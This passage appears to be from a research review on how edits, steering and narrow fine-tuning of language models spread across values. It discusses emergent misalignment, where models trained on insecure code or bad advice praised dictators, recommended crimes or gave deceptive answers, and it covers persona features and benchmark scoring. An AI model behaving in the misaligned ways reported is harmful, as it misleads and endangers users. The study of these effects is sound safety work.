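The layered view fits traits best. If cruelty is unkindness plus a difference, adding the cruelty vector also adds unkindness. The view can also explain how a general rule applies to particular cases, because deceiving this buyer is a kind of deception. Suppose the first entry of a vector stands for deception, the second for the buyer and the third for a patient. Lying to the buyer is (2, 1, 0), lying to the patient is (2, 0, 1) and helping the buyer is (0, 1, 0). If a model's disapproval score for an act equals the first entry, both lies score 2 and helping the buyer scores 0, with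 no separate instruction for either person.

An exception is harder to add. Subtracting twice the second entry lowers disapproval of lying to the buyer to 0 and leaves the patient protected. But it also lowers disapproval of everything else done to the buyer, including theft, by 2. In this simple representation, permitting lies to one person also reduces disapproval of other harms to that person, although permission to lie doesn't entail permission for those harms.

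The layered view barely applies to goals, because booking air freight isn't a kind of punctual delivery. The rule view applies directly. If a model works out its subgoals from its goals and beliefs, changing its belief about shipping should change the booking. Deleting only the booking after the model has computed it would leave the goal in place, and the model might look for another fast route. Removing one way of pursuing a harmful goal could therefore achieve very little.

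The experiments on countries don't settle these questions about values and goals. A table lists one correct continent for each country, while traits vary in degree and appear across many situations. A model could link France to Europe through stored facts and link cruelty to unkindness in some other way.

### When values are associated but not entailed

Two values can change together because a model has learned to associate them, even though neither entails the other. The isolation standard is right for these cases. If a model rates a sentence's grammar lower because the sentence describes a crime, separating the grammatical judgment from the moral one corrects an error.

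Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, found this error in many models. They wrote 17 sentences about actions from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical mistakes. People's ratings of the 68 sentences for morality and for grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. For Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, the correlation was 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model rated the grammar of a well-formed sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop at −3.77, and the grammar of one about paying for clean water projects at 9.29.

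The model also tended to price an object lower when the sentence mentioned it near a harmful act. Cho and colleagues reversed the part of the activation along a direction for morality. At the best layer, this raised the correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's valuations and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55, and its grammar ratings also improved. The intervention made its moral ratings less accurate, so it is useful for testing what causes the effect but is a poor way to correct it.

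The influence was mostly one-way, with moral content affecting the other ratings more than they affected moral ratings. Entailment is also one-way, so asymmetry alone can't show whether one value entails another or is only associated with it. That depends on whether a coherent agent could have one without the other. For example, an agent can think a crime is wrong and the sentence describing it is grammatical.

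### Narrow training that spreads to unrelated conduct

The best-known case of values changing together is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. According to the summary in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), the trained model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in response to questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

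Training on secure code didn't have this effect, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes in its summary of the experiment. The effect also largely disappeared when the requests presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, so the result depended on the apparent intention behind the code as well as its content.

Nothing in training on insecure code entails praise for dictators. A programmer can write insecure code through carelessness, and even one who does so maliciously may hate dictators. The rule against deception entails a rule against each particular deception, but an instance of harm doesn't entail a general policy of harm. If the model treats the code as evidence about which kind of character to imitate, that inference is inductive. Once the model has adopted a malicious character, that character may entail some further behaviour, while other behaviour may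 only be typical of such characters in stories.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) extended the result to bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. For each area they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on either kind of wrong answer produced misalignment on a set of 44 other prompts, while training on correct answers didn't. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

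To find the cause inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents. They

1. measured which latents became more active after the harmful training;
2. steered the original model with each of the 1,000 most promising ones;
3. kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment, and looked at the texts on which they fired.

The strongest latent fired on speech by morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the trained models. Several of the other latents represented sarcasm. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and steering in the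 opposite direction returned misaligned models to near their original rates.

Wang and colleagues' more detailed tests suggest that these features are better described as a set of partly separate characters than as one general trait from which every kind of misconduct follows. The toxic persona latent increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, which a latent for sarcasm did increase. The misaligned models also differed in which kinds of bad behaviour they showed.

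Nadaf looked for such a structure before any harmful training. He gave a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters each answer twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once after an instruction that described the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the differences between the activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf took four directions from these differences in each of four subject areas. On a scale where 1 means that two sets of directions span the same subspace, the average overlap between areas was 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

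Removing the shared persona subspace throughout training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. But removing the persona subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so in this model the intervention couldn't prevent broad misalignment while preserving the narrow behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites related work arguing that broad misalignment is easier to produce than the narrow kind.

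The misalignment is easy to reverse in at least some cases. Wang and colleagues retrained the model that had learned insecure code on about 120 examples of secure code, which almost eliminated the misaligned answers. Retraining on a similar amount of correct health advice reduced misaligned answers to 0.5%, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than retraining on secure code did. Broad misalignment can therefore decrease while the model keeps more of its tendency to write insecure code, which also suggests that the link between the two is weaker than entailment.

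### How robust is the effect?

By 2026, researchers had produced emergent misalignment in many models, but they disagreed about how common it was and what caused it. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, replicated it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They compared each model trained on insecure code with the same model trained on secure code, so that they wouldn't count general damage from training as misalignment. The misalignment usually appeared late in training. In 5 of the 7 training runs that showed it, they could avoid it by stopping training early and still keep at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

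Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained 8 open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out prompts from the subject of the training. Their score for each behaviour is

(rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

The score is the rise in a model's rate of deceptive answers, divided by the largest rise possible. A model that was deceptive in 50% of answers before training and 75% afterwards scores 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its answers that were counted as deceptive may have been mistakes. The training method changed only some parts of the Qwen model, which could explain its low score.

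Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation to model size, though their largest model had 70 billion parameters. On average across the eight models, insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, which agrees with Schreiber and Goldstein's results for smaller models. But it increased discrimination, with a score of 0.18, so Betley's questions did not measure all of the change.

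Among pairs of trained models with the same overall misalignment rate on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. A single misalignment rate therefore can't show which values changed, let alone which changes followed from others.

Harmless training can also produce apparent misalignment. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, reports that after training on aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) counted as misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that small properties of the training data strongly affected the results. For example, misaligned models seemed to recover after a few good examples largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Framing insecure code as educational also doesn't always reduce misalignment. In Nadaf's tests of freely written answers, misalignment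 rates were 1.8 to 5.2% for insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% for the same code framed as educational.

Cho and colleagues suspect that different kinds of "good" lie close together in the activations, and that this causes both emergent misalignment and their entangled ratings. They haven't tested this. If they are right, training that reverses one kind of value could reverse others too, even if none of the values entails another.

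### Side effects of steering one trait

Steering makes it easier to study these links, because researchers can change one trait at a time without retraining. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors for this purpose in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. Researchers prompt the model to give answers that show the trait and answers that don't, and subtract the average activations:

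v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it.

If the answers that show cruelty are also unkind, v will contain both differences. This suits a consistent edit, but v will also contain anything else that happens to distinguish the two sets of answers, such as a sarcastic style.

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied the method to 53 traits in two open models. Many useful traits, including all nine related to working as an agent, were already strong and hardly increased with steering. A test of entailment has to avoid such traits, because an entailed trait that is already at its maximum can't visibly increase when the trait that entails it is strengthened. Zeng and colleagues also steered 171 pairs of traits in one of the models. Some pairs weakened each other, but never when the model already showed one of the two traits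 by default.

Steering usually changes much more than its target. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered about 50 behaviours in each of three small open models and measured the effects on 67. Between 33 and 50% of the pairs of steered and measured behaviours showed a significant side effect, typically 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale. One pattern, mostly the difference between short answers and long, detailed ones, accounted for about 64% of the variation.

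When two behaviours each affected the other, the effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26% of cases. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Simple entailment wouldn't produce opposite signs. If cruelty entails unkindness, adding cruelty should increase unkindness, and adding unkindness should increase cruelty or leave it unchanged. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, so measuring the angle between two value vectors is a poor substitute for testing the edit.

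Other studies vary widely in how well they steer one trait without changing others. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering towards nervousness also increased carelessness, but by only 18% as much. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested vectors for five traits, and all five mainly made the model act more autonomously. The vector for persistence had a standardised effect of 1.29 on autonomy and 0.52 on persistence. Describing that edit as a successful change in persistence would be badly misleading, because it mainly changed autonomy, which is a different trait.

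Forcing the vectors apart has a drawback, as it did for cities. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that making personality directions perpendicular reduced the dependence between them but made steering substantially less effective. The paper suggests that this moved the edits away from activations the model normally produces. Some of the removed overlap may have been accidental, but overlap between traits that entail one another would be a necessary part of the edit.

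### Benchmarks that count every change as a fault

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measure side effects across nine areas of safety, using 18 datasets. Their score for entanglement is

√(average of (score after steering − score before)²),

where the average covers the datasets outside the target. Squaring removes the sign, so an improvement of ten points counts the same as a loss of ten points.

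Many of the side effects they found are clearly unwanted. Social behaviours, such as avoiding flattery, worsened by up to 76%. Steering against hallucination (making false or unsupported statements) shifted one model's political answers 25% to the right and another's 28% to the left, although truthfulness doesn't entail a shift in either direction.

The score is harder to justify for related targets. Siu and colleagues distinguish hallucinations that contradict a supplied text from those that no source supports. When they steer against one kind, they count any change in the other as entanglement. This makes sense if the aim is to change only one kind. If the aim is to make the model truthful in general, both kinds should decrease, but an edit that reduced both would score worse than one that reduced only the target.

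*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) combines eleven measures of side effects and counts only losses. No method of steering activations was better overall than prompting the model to show the trait. This is a good reason to include a prompt as a baseline, as researchers did for factual edits. Neither benchmark separates the changes that an edit requires from other changes.

Work on editing moral judgments has the same gap. *CounterMoral* (2026) presents editing as a way to change particular moral judgments "without side effects in other knowledge domains". It is reasonable to want a model's knowledge of arithmetic or geography to stay the same, but this aim doesn't specify what should happen to other moral judgments. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) found that one targeted edit could change a model's moral accuracy across many scenarios. Some of those changes would be correct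 if the edit concerned a general rule, but most would be errors if it concerned one exceptional case.

### How models arrange compatible and opposing values

Some researchers predict which values should change together. They usually start from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges human values in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) made a steering vector for each of 20 values, spaced 18 degrees apart on the circle, and tested whether the angles between the vectors matched the angles between the values.

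In Qwen3.5-9B, the best method produced vectors with a rank correlation of 0.51 with the theory's circle of values. When researchers steered a single value, this method and others that compared activations also tended to strengthen compatible values and weaken opposing ones. Methods that trained a vector to produce the desired answers steered the target value about as well, but their vectors had no significant relation to the circle, and their effects on other values were less predictable. Success in steering the target value therefore gives little information about whether an edit preserves the links between values.

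*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) also recovered a rough circle from ten value directions, and two dimensions explained 72.5% of the variation. *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025), however, inferred a graph of which values influence which others inside a model, and this graph predicted the side effects of steering better than one based on Schwartz's theory of human values.

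Compatibility between values is weaker than entailment. Someone who values achievement is more likely to value power, but can value one without the other. Strengthening both in a model would make it resemble people more closely, but wouldn't necessarily make it more consistent.

The values that Abootorabi and colleagues studied belong to broader families, so their data could support a test closer to entailment. They measured whether steering one value affected others in the same family. Researchers could instead steer a specific value and check whether the model endorses the broader value above it in the taxonomy. The taxonomy would stipulate the entailment, as with countries and continents in *RAVEL*.

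### Scoring two edits that both hit their target

A hypothetical test shows how much the choice of standard matters. Suppose a model agrees to tell any lie a user requests, and researchers want it to adopt the rule "Never deceive anyone". They try two edits, and after either one, the model correctly answers the target question by saying that it should never deceive anyone.

The researchers then use 100 prompts that request particular lies, such as hiding a car's crash history from a buyer. The new rule entails that the model should refuse all of them. Another 100 prompts cover unrelated topics, such as arithmetic and geography. Edit A changes 60 of the entailed answers, all to refusals, and 15 of the unrelated ones. Edit B changes none of the 200.

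| | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation: every answer should stay the same | (40 + 85)/200 = 62.5% | (100 + 100)/200 = 100% |
| Consistency: entailed answers should change and unrelated ones should not | (60 + 85)/200 = 72.5% | (0 + 100)/200 = 50% |

The ranking reverses under isolation. Edit B is perfect by this criterion, even though the model still tells every lie it told before and now also recites a rule against deception. Edit A fails to correct 40 lies and changes 15 answers that have nothing to do with honesty, but it is the only edit that made the model more honest.

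A combined consistency score can still hide this difference. With 100 entailed prompts, 900 unrelated ones and the same rates of change, edit A would score (60 + 765)/1,000 = 82.5%, and edit B would score 90%. Edit A scores higher only if more than a fifth of the prompts are entailed. Reporting the two groups separately is better because it shows that edit A gets 60% of the entailed answers and 85% of the unrelated answers right, while edit B gets 0% and 100%.

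A test of a value edit should also include prompts about traits that are associated with the edited value but not entailed by it. A model that becomes more honest might also become blunter, but honesty doesn't entail bluntness, so this change should count as a side effect. People would have to agree beforehand on which answers follow from the edit. Cases they may disagree about, such as whether planning a surprise party is deception, are poor test items. The test should score the model's answers rather than the activation of a deception latent, because such a latent can miss particular kinds of deception.

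Each kind of entailment needs its own edits. For traits, researchers could add cruelty and test for unkindness, then remove unkindness and test for cruelty. For rules, they could add one instance and check that the model doesn't adopt the whole rule, an overgeneralisation that emergent misalignment may involve. For goals, they could change only the belief that air freight is the fastest route and see whether the model changes its booking. They could also delete only the plan to book air freight. If the model then books air freight again, or looks for another route that would arrive by Friday, the edit has removed one plan but not the goal that produced it.
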